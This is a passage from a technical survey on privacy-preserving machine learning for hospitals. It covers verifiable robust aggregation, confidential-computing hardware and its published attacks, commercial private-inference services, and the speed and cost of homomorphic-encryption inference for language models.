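Several servers can check or filter updates together if each holds only a random-looking part of every update. Even a norm check can go wrong, because the servers use modular arithmetic, in which a large number can appear small. For instance, the square of 10 is 0 modulo 100. One earlier protocol could accept an update 50 times over the limit. *PINE* (2023) verifies the exact norm by also checking that a few combinations of the update's numbers stay small, and usually increases the amount of data each participant sends by only a small fraction.

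The arrangement depends on independent servers. Ma and colleagues doubt that one company can keep its own servers truly isolated from each other. Su, Bangalore and colleagues also point out in *SCIF* that if a server is malicious, several of these systems, including Prio and ELSA, still mainly protect privacy but no longer guarantee that the inputs are valid.

Medians and Krum are harder to compute than a norm. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program working on hidden values can't take shortcuts that depend on them, because the shortcuts would reveal something about the values. Each comparison therefore takes as long as the worst case. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) applies Multi-Krum to hidden updates. With 20 hospitals, Krum compares 190 pairs of updates by distance. Each update has 10 million weights, so the parties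 would have to compute 1.9 billion squared differences in every round.

*Giskard* (2026) finds the median of hidden values through a series of counts instead of sorting them. In the five-hospital example, each hospital first reports in secret-shared form whether its value is at most 16. A committee adds the answers and gets four out of five, so the median is at most 16. The committee then asks about 8, 4, 2 and 1. Three hospitals have values of at most 1, but none is at most 0.5, so the median lies between 0.5 and 1. The committee checks that each answer is a valid yes or no, so an attacker can change a count by at most one. Each question can cover all 10 million weights at once, and 16 questions give 16-bit precision. *Giskard* also adds noise to the counts, which makes the median approximate.

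A privately computed result may still expose the most unusual participants. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) calculates a trimmed mean from the ordinary mean and the extreme values. For the five hospitals, this gives (5 × 4.8 − 0.9 − 20)/3 = 1.03. The calculation hides the three middle values but reveals 0.9 and 20. If the 20 came from the only children's hospital, the others could probably guess whose it was.

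The server might also cheat by excluding honest hospitals. Lesaignoux and colleagues let the server read the updates but require it to prove that it filtered them correctly. The server compares the direction of each update with that of the sum, leaves out those that differ too much, and publishes zero-knowledge proofs of each step. Outsiders don't learn which updates it left out, or how many, which makes it harder for attackers to work out how to stay just inside the threshold. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average across the poisoning attacks tested, and producing and checking the proofs took minutes. The design protects the hospitals from a server that lies about its filtering, but it doesn't stop the server from using the updates to learn about their patients.

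### Checking updates inside a TEE

A TEE can apply the same rules without these slow calculations. Each hospital checks the attestation and encrypts its update so that only the approved program can read it. Inside the TEE, the program decrypts the updates, computes the median or runs Multi-Krum, and releases only the result. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite the SEAR system as an example of robust aggregation in a TEE.

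The 20 decrypted updates occupy 800 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can sort the 20 values for each of the 10 million weights in seconds. A TEE can therefore run a full robust rule on the hospitals' model with far less computation than the alternatives. But the hospitals have to trust the hardware, because an attacker who breaks into it can read every update. They also still have to choose a rule, and a median computed inside a TEE still discards the children's hospital's values.

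## Running training and inference in protected hardware

A TEE lets a server combine updates, train a model or answer queries using readable data at close to normal speed. But the hospitals have to rely on a remote processor that they can't inspect.

### From encrypted memory to the release of data

Cloud companies divide each physical machine into virtual machines that behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read all their memory. Newer server processors can run confidential virtual machines, which the hypervisor can start, pause and stop, but whose memory it cannot read. AMD's version of this technology is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

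Suppose the institute rents a confidential virtual machine to combine the hospitals' updates. The steps below follow the description of AMD's version in *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026). Intel's version is similar.

1. A small security processor on the chip generates a random key for the virtual machine. Circuits in the memory controller use it to encrypt everything that leaves the chip for the memory modules, so the hypervisor sees only encrypted data.
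2. The hypervisor still decides where in memory each piece of data goes, so it could try to substitute an old encrypted copy for a new one. To catch this, the hardware keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each part of memory and checks it whenever the memory is used.
3. Before the program starts, the security processor computes a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. This hash is called the measurement, and changing a single line of the program changes it.
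4. The program creates an encryption key pair. The security processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware version and a value that ties the report to the program's public key. The signing key comes from a secret that the factory stored in the chip, and AMD issues a certificate for it.
5. Each hospital checks the signature and certificate, compares the measurement with that of the approved program, and confirms that debugging is off. Only then does it encrypt its update with the program's public key.

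The report should also include a random number the hospital has just chosen. Otherwise, an attacker could present an old report from a machine that has since changed.

Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which sit outside the CPU's protected chip. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how each GPU starts in a protected state, produces its own attestation and releases its session keys only after the attestation check succeeds. The hardware then encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPU, and over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

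### Who the hospitals still have to trust

A TEE replaces trust in many parties with trust in the chip maker. The hospitals have to assume AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys safe and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws.

The hospitals also have to trust the program. The measurement identifies the program but does not show that it is safe, so a program with a backdoor still produces a valid attestation. The hospitals could read the source code, but they would still need to know that the measured program came from it. A reproducible build lets them check this, because anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same measurement.

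Finally, they have to trust anyone with physical access to the running machine. According to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP assumes that these people will not attach probes to the memory or tamper with the chip's power supply. In most clouds, the company that owns the building also runs the hypervisor. The design therefore protects against the company's software administrators but still requires trust in its technicians.

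Some information can leak even if everyone behaves as assumed. Cohere's *Security Model*, which documents a commercial service of this kind, lists message timing, message size and side-channel attacks on the hardware among the remaining risks. The operator can also switch the machine off at any time.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid measured how much the protection slowed a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs by running the same work with the protection on and off. The table shows how much less text the machine produced per second during inference and how much longer each training step took.

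| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Inference on one GPU, modified software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

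Arithmetic hardly slows down, because the GPU calculates on decrypted numbers inside the protected chip. The slowdown comes from communication, because each CPU instruction to start a GPU calculation crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with a 9-billion-weight model, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation. Protection lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and the instruction delays account for about 2.2 milliseconds of that increase (185 × 12 microseconds). Twelve microseconds is a minimum, though. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per step, protection added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per instruction.

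Software can avoid most of this penalty by recording the whole sequence of instructions once and submitting it as a single package. In the artificial test, doing so reduced it from 141% to 4%.

The 34 to 39% loss has a related cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of the loss by moving the copying to a separate worker process, but the software's standard releases did not yet include this change. A hospital that runs a standard release in confidential mode may therefore see the worst figure in the table.

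Splitting a layer across several GPUs adds another source of slowdown. The GPUs have to exchange partial results, and encrypting NVLink reduced its bandwidth by 10 to 18%. Better serving software can't remove this slowdown. Most of the traffic that delays inference occurs while the model reads the prompt, so the slowdown matters less when the answer is long. Encryption slows training more because the GPUs exchange data throughout.

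Asad and Grunseid have a commercial interest in these figures because their employer, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing. They cite a similar low single-digit result from NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs. They also cite a separate study that found the same delay in sending instructions on the older H100 GPU. That finding supports their explanation but not their percentages. Their inference results vary by about two percentage points between single runs, and they did not measure start-up, attestation or traffic between machines. A buyer can repeat the main comparison by running its own workload on one machine in both modes.

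The hospitals' model of 10 million weights fits easily on one GPU, so encrypted NVLink would not slow it down. Any slowdown would depend mostly on how their software sends instructions. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, protection would increase the time to copy a model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each to a GPU from about 3 seconds to 40, but the machine copies the model only when it starts.

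### Four services and what an outsider can check

Google trains its keyboard models in TEEs, but the best-known commercial uses of TEEs are for inference. Four companies now offer services that they say prevent even their own staff from reading a user's request. The services differ in how much of that claim an outsider can verify.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the model on a user's device, using its own chips in its own data centres. Each server presents an attestation to the user's device, and Converge Digest reports that the measurements can be checked against a public transparency log. The log makes it harder to give one user a compromised version, because that version would have to appear in the public record. Besides comparing hashes, researchers can download the program files for each release. Apple's *Security research on Private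 Cloud Compute* explains how they can run these files in a virtual environment on a Mac and modify them to see how they behave.

In June 2026, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run on Google Cloud. Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google's cloud* quotes Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, as saying that the Google deployment uses Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple now has to protect its users from Google's administrators. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple keeps its own append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service. It also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, so that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not be enough to expose that data.

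Google announced its Private AI Compute service in November 2025. Pixel phones connect to servers protected by AMD's SEV-SNP (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and the AI models run on Google's own chips, called TPUs. Google describes the TPU platform's security as "comparable to a typical TEE". But Google both designs and operates the TPUs, so a user who distrusts Google has no independent chip maker to rely on for that part of the system.

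Google paid for an outside review by the security consultancy NCC Group (2025), which spent 100 person-days on it. NCC found that timing could reveal who had sent a request, even though the request passed through a relay meant to hide the sender's address. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users adds noise. The finding matters because an operator who can recognise a particular user could try to send that person's requests to a compromised machine.

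Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages. Meta (2025) describes how the company tries to prevent this kind of targeting. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it runs the real WhatsApp app but doesn't identify the user. It then connects through another company's relay, so Meta doesn't see the phone's internet address. Finally, it checks the server's attestation against a log that Meta doesn't control. NCC Group's *Meta Whatsapp Message Summarization Service* (2025) says that Cloudflare keeps this log and that the log also records hashes of the prompts Meta gives the model.

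A system can have serious security flaws even when its processor is sound. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems, eight of them severe enough to have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. According to CyberInsider, Meta fixed most of them before launch. One lesson was that data left out of the measurement should never be trusted. If a program reads some of its settings from the host after the security processor has measured it, the host can change what the program does without changing the attestation.

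The full report, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), also found that outsiders could not reproduce the program image. A hash in Cloudflare's log may show that every user gets the same program, but without reproducing the image, outsiders can't tell whether that program matches any source code Meta publishes. The auditors also noted that the system did not mask the length of the model's answers, which can hint at their content.

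*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added an encrypted version of its Model Vault on 16 September 2026. Each business customer gets dedicated machines with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere's software on the customer's side checks the attestation before sending a prompt. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, every answer comes with a certificate that identifies the hardware and software that produced it. A hospital could keep these certificates for its auditors.

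Intel's Trust Authority service compares the attestation with the approved measurements. On machines with TDX, Intel therefore both makes the processor and checks its attestation, although Cohere offers a way to verify the Intel service itself. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the program images inside the TEE as open source and auditable, but Kerner reported at the launch that Cohere was still planning to publish the full serving software.

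| Service | Protected hardware | Evidence available to an outsider | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips; on Google Cloud, Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs | Public log, and program files that researchers can run themselves | Chips and physical security |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP and Google TPUs | Published summary of NCC Group's review | Google as both maker and operator of the TPUs |
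| Meta Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs | Log kept by Cloudflare, and two published audits | Match between program and source code; chips and physical security |
| Cohere Model Vault | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs | Certificate with every answer | Intel's checking service, any unpublished software, chips and physical security |

Of the four, Apple gives outsiders the most direct way to examine the software. None of this evidence shows whether someone has tampered with the machine itself.

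### TEE.fail and repeated ciphertexts

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which describes an attack that needs physical access to the server. They built a device that records the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory modules. Earlier estimates put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple tools.

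The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. Suppose a program repeatedly stores "yes" or "no" at one address, and an observer sees the encrypted values 7F, 7F and C2. The observer can tell that the third answer differs from the first two, and learning any one answer reveals the others. Adding a new value to each encryption would prevent this. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger protection but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped that protection in the server versions so that they could cover as much as a terabyte.

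The researchers extracted the key used to authenticate attestations from an Intel machine that passed every official check. With that key, they could sign a report falsely stating that any program was running in a genuine TEE. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. An AMD feature hides the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the signals on the wires.

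NVIDIA's attestation failed too, because it depends on the CPU's. A GPU's report shows that a genuine protected GPU exists somewhere, and the user relies on attested software on the CPU to confirm that that GPU is doing the work. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's attestation, they presented a report from a GPU in another computer and ran the work with no protection.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. Changes to individual programs could help, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that they are likely to be expensive. It also reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside research.

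### Forged attestation without touching the machine

An attacker does not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that forges attestations on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

Their attack defeats a protection against old firmware. An operator might install an outdated version with a known flaw and exploit it to steal the chip's signing key. AMD therefore gives each firmware version a different key. The chip derives each key by repeatedly hashing a secret seed, with more rounds for older versions. Because nobody can reverse a hash, firmware version 3 can compute the keys for versions 2 and 1 but not for version 4. An attacker who breaks version 3 still can't pretend to run version 4, so the hospitals can insist on version 4.

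The seed must stay secret because anyone who has it can compute the key for every firmware version. AMD's designers blocked software from reading the seed after the chip starts, but did not stop privileged software from altering the place where the chip stores it. Shen and Qin used a known flaw to run their own code on the security processor, then altered that storage to recover the seed. This let them produce a valid attestation for any firmware version, including the newest.

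They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so the hospitals could refuse to send data to processors of that generation. In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD acknowledges a different flaw in its newer fourth- and fifth-generation processors that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a protected program's data.

### Do the replies hold when the operator is the adversary?

The chip makers have responded to TEE.fail mainly by saying they never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such attacks remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures. Both positions match the companies' earlier documents. Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm the decision to exclude them.

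That reply is reasonable for a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider and worries about hackers or other customers. It is much weaker when the point of the TEE is to avoid trusting the operator, who usually has the easiest physical access. If the institute kept the server on site, it could attach a device like the researchers' and read every hospital's update. Moving the server to one of the hospitals would let that hospital do the same.

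The boundary is also less fixed than the replies suggest. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD calls a different physical attack out of scope but provides updates against it anyway. Asad and colleagues describe how AMD also added a startup check for memory modules that misreport their size. Firmware could address both of these problems, but not the repeated ciphertexts.

In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD calls the first stage of the attack on Milan a legacy issue that an update fixed in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the exposed seed, AMD answered that no action was necessary because an attacker would first need to exploit the older flaw.

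This protects owners who keep their own machines up to date, but a dishonest operator can reinstall the old firmware. The part of the chip that loads the firmware can't be changed and doesn't prevent this. The operator could extract the seed once, reinstall the newest version and then sign any reports it liked. SEV-SNP's versioned keys are meant to stop such an operator, so AMD's reply doesn't meet SEV-SNP's own design goal.

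Other researchers have tried to protect against physical attacks by proving where a machine is. Ordinary attestation shows which program is running on a genuine chip, but not whether the chip is in a guarded data centre. Trail of Bits found this weakness in Meta's system, which did not tie the attestation to Meta's own machines.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second attestation from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how a computer started. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its data centres. A hospital would check that the processor's report and the TPM's report describe the same start-up and come from the same physical machine. An operator with a stolen Intel key could then not pass off a home computer as one in the cloud, because it would lack a TPM certified by the provider. The prototype runs on Google Cloud with Intel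 TDX. AMD's processors do not yet record enough about software loaded after start-up for the same method to work.

Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option: accepting only listed individual processors known to be in secure places. Apple's ledger of Google's hardware appears to serve a similar purpose. Such a list can keep out an unknown machine, but it does not by itself reveal a probe that someone later attaches to a listed one.

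Proof of location works well when the adversary is the institute and it rents from an independent cloud company, because the institute can't enter the building or secretly move the work elsewhere. It adds little if the cloud company is the adversary, since that company both certifies the TPMs and controls the building. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the data centre as trusted, arguing that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain from such an attack. This is a good reason to think management wouldn't order an attack, but it doesn't apply to a bribed technician, who would not bear that loss.

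Proof of location would not have stopped the Milan attack by a cloud administrator either, because the machine would have been where the provider said it was. The hospitals' best option is therefore to rent from a company with no interest in their data, demand proof of location and exclude processors with known flaws. If they are unwilling to trust the owner of the building at all, they need a method such as homomorphic encryption.

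## Answering queries on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a hospital use a model on someone else's server without trusting the hardware or the people with access to it. The main drawback is the extra computing time. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* that language models run roughly 10,000 times slower under encryption than they do normally.

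### A toy scheme

Suppose the hospital's secret key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 97. To encrypt a message m, the hospital chooses a random number a and a small random error e, and multiplies m by a scale of 10. The ciphertext is the pair (a, 7a + e + 10m).

- To encrypt 2 with a = 12 and e = 1, the hospital computes 84 + 1 + 20 = 105, which is 8 modulo 97. The ciphertext is (12, 8).
- To encrypt 3 with a = 30 and e = 1, it computes 210 + 1 + 30 = 241, which is 47 modulo 97. The ciphertext is (30, 47).

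The server adds the two pairs and gets (42, 55). To decrypt, the hospital subtracts 7 times the first number from the second, which gives 55 − 294 = −239, or 52 modulo 97. Dividing by the scale gives 5.2, which rounds to 5.

The error protects the key. Without it, the first ciphertext would be (12, 7), and anyone who guessed that the message was 2 could solve 12 × key + 20 = 7 modulo 97 to find the key. Even with the error, an attacker could try every possible key in this example, because the key is a single small number. Real schemes use polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients and a modulus with hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to solve the resulting equations when each contains an unknown error.

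The error also limits how much the server can calculate. The sum above has an error of 2, and a sum of six such ciphertexts would have an error of 6, enough to make the rounded result wrong. Multiplication increases the error faster. The two ciphertexts hide the values 21 and 31, whose product is 651. The scale of the product is 10 × 10 = 100, so 651 stands for 6.51 and rounds to 7, although 2 × 3 is 6. The product is also too large for a modulus of 97.

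A larger scale and modulus solve both problems. With a scale of 1,000 and the same errors, the product is 2,001 × 3,001 = 6,005,001, which stands for 6.005. The server can compute this product without seeing either value, but the result depends on the square of the key as well as the key itself. The hospital therefore gives the server an evaluation key, which the server can use to convert the result back to an ordinary ciphertext but not to decrypt it.

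### Levels and bootstrapping

After each multiplication, the server divides the ciphertext by 1,000 to restore the original scale, which also divides the modulus by 1,000. If every result stays below 10, a modulus of 10¹⁵ allows three multiplications in a row. The modulus is then 10⁶, which is too small to hold the next product. Each multiplication a ciphertext can still undergo is called a level.

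Bootstrapping restores the levels without decrypting anything. In the toy scheme, the server first treats (42, 55) as a ciphertext with a much larger modulus. This changes the hidden value from 52 to −239, a difference of three times 97, because the value is no longer reduced modulo 97. The server removes the difference by computing a polynomial that approximates a sine wave repeating every 97, which has the same height at −239 and at 52. A sine wave is almost a straight line near zero, so the result is close to the original value if that value is small compared with the old modulus.

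Bootstrapping itself uses up levels. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses settings that leave 13 levels after each bootstrap. One bootstrap takes 368.4 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Much of the work on encrypted inference therefore aims to bootstrap less often.

### Many numbers in one ciphertext

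CKKS works on the same principle but treats the error as part of the answer, like the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. It also packs many numbers into each ciphertext, in positions called slots. A ciphertext with 65,536 coefficients usually has 32,768 slots, and one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once.

To combine numbers in different slots, the server has to rotate the ciphertext, for example from (5, 6, 7, 8) to (6, 7, 8, 5). Rotations are slow because they also change the key under which the numbers are encrypted, and the server has to use another evaluation key to change it back.

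Rotations make it possible to multiply a matrix by an encrypted list of numbers. Suppose the matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the encrypted list is (5, 6). The server works along the diagonals of the matrix:

1. It multiplies the main diagonal (1, 4) by (5, 6), slot by slot, to get (5, 24).
2. It rotates the list to (6, 5) and multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), to get (12, 15).
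3. It adds the results to get (17, 39), which is the correct product.

This uses only one level because the server can do the multiplications in parallel. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would need 4,095 rotations, but grouping the rotations in blocks of 64 reduces the number to about 126.

A different layout can eliminate these rotations. In *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each ciphertext holds one number from every token's list, so the server can multiply whole ciphertexts by single weights and add the results. Multiplying two encrypted matrices still requires rotations, but MOAI needs only 9,648 for all the matrix products in BERT-base, while an earlier system, THOR, needs 2.3 times as many.

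### A transformer layer under encryption

Most language models are transformers, which pass the embeddings of a text through a series of similar layers. Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. Each layer works as follows:

1. It normalises each token's numbers by dividing them by their root mean square.
2. It multiplies them by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for each token. (This "key" has nothing to do with encryption.)
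3. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, which gives a score for each pair.
4. It applies softmax, which turns a token's scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
5. It uses these shares to average the values, and multiplies the result by another weight matrix.
6. It normalises again, expands each token to 14,336 numbers with further weight matrices, applies a curved function called an activation, and shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers.

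CKKS can compute the matrix products directly. Multiplying by the weights takes less computation because the server has them unencrypted, while comparing queries with keys and averaging the values require multiplying encrypted numbers by each other. Normalisation, softmax and the activation function need square roots, divisions and exponentials, which CKKS does not support. The server replaces these operations with polynomial approximations, which need only additions and multiplications.

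Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For scores of 0 and −4, the shares are 0.982 and 0.018. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing method that first shrinks the scores. Dividing them by 4 gives 0 and −1, with exponentials of 1 and 0.368. The server squares both exponentials and divides each square by the sum of the squares, which gives 0.881 and 0.119. Repeating this step gives the original shares, 0.982 and 0.018. The polynomial for the exponential now has to be accurate only between −1 and 0. The divisions also need a polynomial, but each token's whole set of scores shares one divisor, so the server can confine this demanding calculation to a few slots.

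Another approach is to change the model. *PowerSoftmax* proposes a version of attention that is stable in training and easy to approximate. *Powerformer* replaces softmax and normalisation in BERT with simpler functions, but its developers then had to retrain the model. A hospital that wants to use an existing model may not have the data or permission to retrain it. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed kept the model unmodified and encrypted the whole prompt.

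### Why unusually large numbers raise the cost

A polynomial approximation is accurate only over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 roughly approximates eˣ near zero. At −1 it gives 0.5 instead of 0.368, but at −4 it gives 5 instead of 0.018. A wider range requires a higher degree, which needs more multiplications and more levels. A polynomial of degree 15 takes four levels, and one of degree 127 takes seven. All slots go through the same polynomial, so a single large number can increase the computation for the others.

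Large language models regularly produce such numbers. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) found inputs to normalisation as large as 2,244 in Llama-2-7B. Many of these outliers appear when the model first meets certain special tokens. They therefore put a few of these tokens in front of every text and calculated their effect in advance, which is safe because the tokens contain nothing about the user. This reduced the largest input to 7.65.

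Other outliers always occur at the same positions in a token's list of numbers. Park and colleagues spread them out with a geometric rotation, which is unrelated to rotating slots. For example, rotating the point (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (7.1, 7.1), which reduces the largest number but keeps the distance from zero the same. They built the opposite rotation into the neighbouring weights so that the model's answers stay the same. With both methods, the largest output of one type of matrix product fell from 311 to 1.9.

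Designers still have to choose the ranges before they see the user's text. Fan and colleagues measured them on Wikipedia articles and web pages and added a 20% safety margin. Clinical notes, with their abbreviations and lists of measurements, might produce larger values. The server can't detect when an encrypted value leaves its range, so hospitals should first run the unencrypted model on their own notes and check that the values stay within the ranges.

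Within the right ranges, the polynomials seem to worsen the model's predictions only slightly. In a test on about 1,000 tokens, Fan and colleagues found that the polynomials raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79. That test ran without encryption, and the paper leaves the figure for the encrypted model blank. They checked the encrypted model's predictions on only one prompt, and it predicted the expected next token in all three runs.

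### Measured speeds

Fan and colleagues' system, Themis, processed 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B in 366.4 seconds on one H100. Their adaptation of THOR, a system designed for BERT, took 1,651.9 seconds with the same model, though THOR's developers might have produced a faster adaptation. With the adapted version, the server spent most of its matrix-product time converting weights into the form that CKKS needs, often converting the same weights repeatedly, while Themis reuses the converted weights.

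*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that decides how to divide encrypted calculations among several GPUs. The team reimplemented Park and colleagues' method for Llama-3-8B and processed 128 encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100, about a quarter of the time Themis took. Eight RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards ran the smaller BERT-Base in 8.1 seconds.

These times cover one pass through the model, which is enough to classify a note or predict one token. Writing a longer text takes another pass for each additional token. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by storing the encrypted keys and values of earlier tokens so that the server doesn't have to recalculate them. Its system generates a token with Llama-3-8B in under 100 seconds on a GPU.

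In most such systems, the client has to decrypt the server's output after every pass, choose the next token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat's system, AR-HE, keeps the whole loop on the server. It computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the chosen token's embedding, still encrypted, and the server adds it to the text without learning which token it was. With GPT-2 small, the first step took 4,630 seconds on one H100 and each further token took 544 seconds.

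| Source | Model and task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 encrypted tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 encrypted tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 encrypted tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens, 128 of them encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s, then 33 s per generated token |
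| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one generated token | GPU | Under 100 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, one generated token | One H100 | 544 s, after a first step of 4,630 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Eight RTX 5090s | 8.1 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-base, average within a batch | One GPU | 142 s per text |

AR-HE is slower than the other systems even though its model, GPT-2 small, is far smaller than Llama-3-8B. Bootstrapping accounts for more of the difference than choosing tokens under encryption does. Each generated token needs 1,072 bootstraps, which at 368.4 milliseconds each take about 395 of the 544 seconds, whereas leaving the choice of token to the client saved only 2.2% of the server's time. You and colleagues measured 18.8 milliseconds for a bootstrap on the same type of GPU, although with different settings. Faster software might therefore shorten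 AR-HE's loop considerably, but nobody has yet measured the combination.

Park and colleagues save time by encrypting only the end of the prompt. In this kind of transformer, earlier tokens never depend on later ones, so the server can process the first 3,968 tokens unencrypted. A hospital could put a treatment guideline there and encrypt only the patient's details, but a guideline for a rare disease would reveal what the patient probably has. The researchers estimated the time for the whole model by timing one layer and multiplying by 32.

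Users of Zhang and colleagues' system could wait much longer for an answer than its average of 142 seconds per text. The layout lets many texts share a ciphertext, and 32,768 slots have room for 256 texts of 128 tokens. At the average rate, a full batch would take about ten hours, and no answer would be ready before the end. That could suit a hospital that analyses its notes overnight, but not a doctor who needs an answer during an appointment.

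### The cost of 1,000 notes a day

Suppose the hospitals want Llama-3-8B to classify 1,000 short clinical notes a day. At 366.4 seconds each, one pass per note takes about 102 GPU-hours, which would require more than four H100s running around the clock. At You and colleagues' 94.5 seconds, the same notes take about 26 GPU-hours, slightly more than one GPU can provide in a day. If ordinary inference is 10,000 times faster than Themis, it would process all the notes in less than a minute. The TEEs described earlier reduced inference speed by less than 40%.

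Splitting each note's calculation among eight H100s would cut the time per note to 25 seconds, but it would more than double the total GPU time because the GPUs often wait for one another. For a large batch, the hospitals should give each GPU its own notes.

The estimate assumes notes of at most 128 tokens, or about 100 words. Notes of 500 tokens would need four passes each, which would take about 407 GPU-hours a day with Themis, and the model couldn't connect a symptom in one part of a note with a drug in another. Generating text takes far more computation than classifying it. At the speeds Park and colleagues estimated, a 50-token summary would take about 28 minutes on eight GPUs, and 1,000 summaries would take about 3,800 GPU-hours.

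A smaller model is much more practical. In tests by You and colleagues, BERT-Base took 15 seconds per text on one H100, so it could classify 1,000 notes in a little over four hours. The hospitals' model is smaller still, with 10 million weights, but its running time would depend on its layers and activations as well as its size.

Faster hardware may change these figures. In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro and colleagues (2025) ran an encrypted pass of GPT-2 more than 200 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. Engineers have also designed chips specifically for homomorphic encryption, but all the times in the table come from GPUs. Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that encrypted inference is still impractical for many applications in which a person waits for the answer. Their conclusion is more credible because they are all affiliated with Duality Technologies, an encryption company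 that would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

### Splitting the calculation between parties

Multi-party computation avoids most of this arithmetic by having several parties work on random-looking shares of each number. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) describes the common arrangement for inference, in which the client and the server each hold one share of each number. They can add shared numbers without communicating, because each party adds its own shares.

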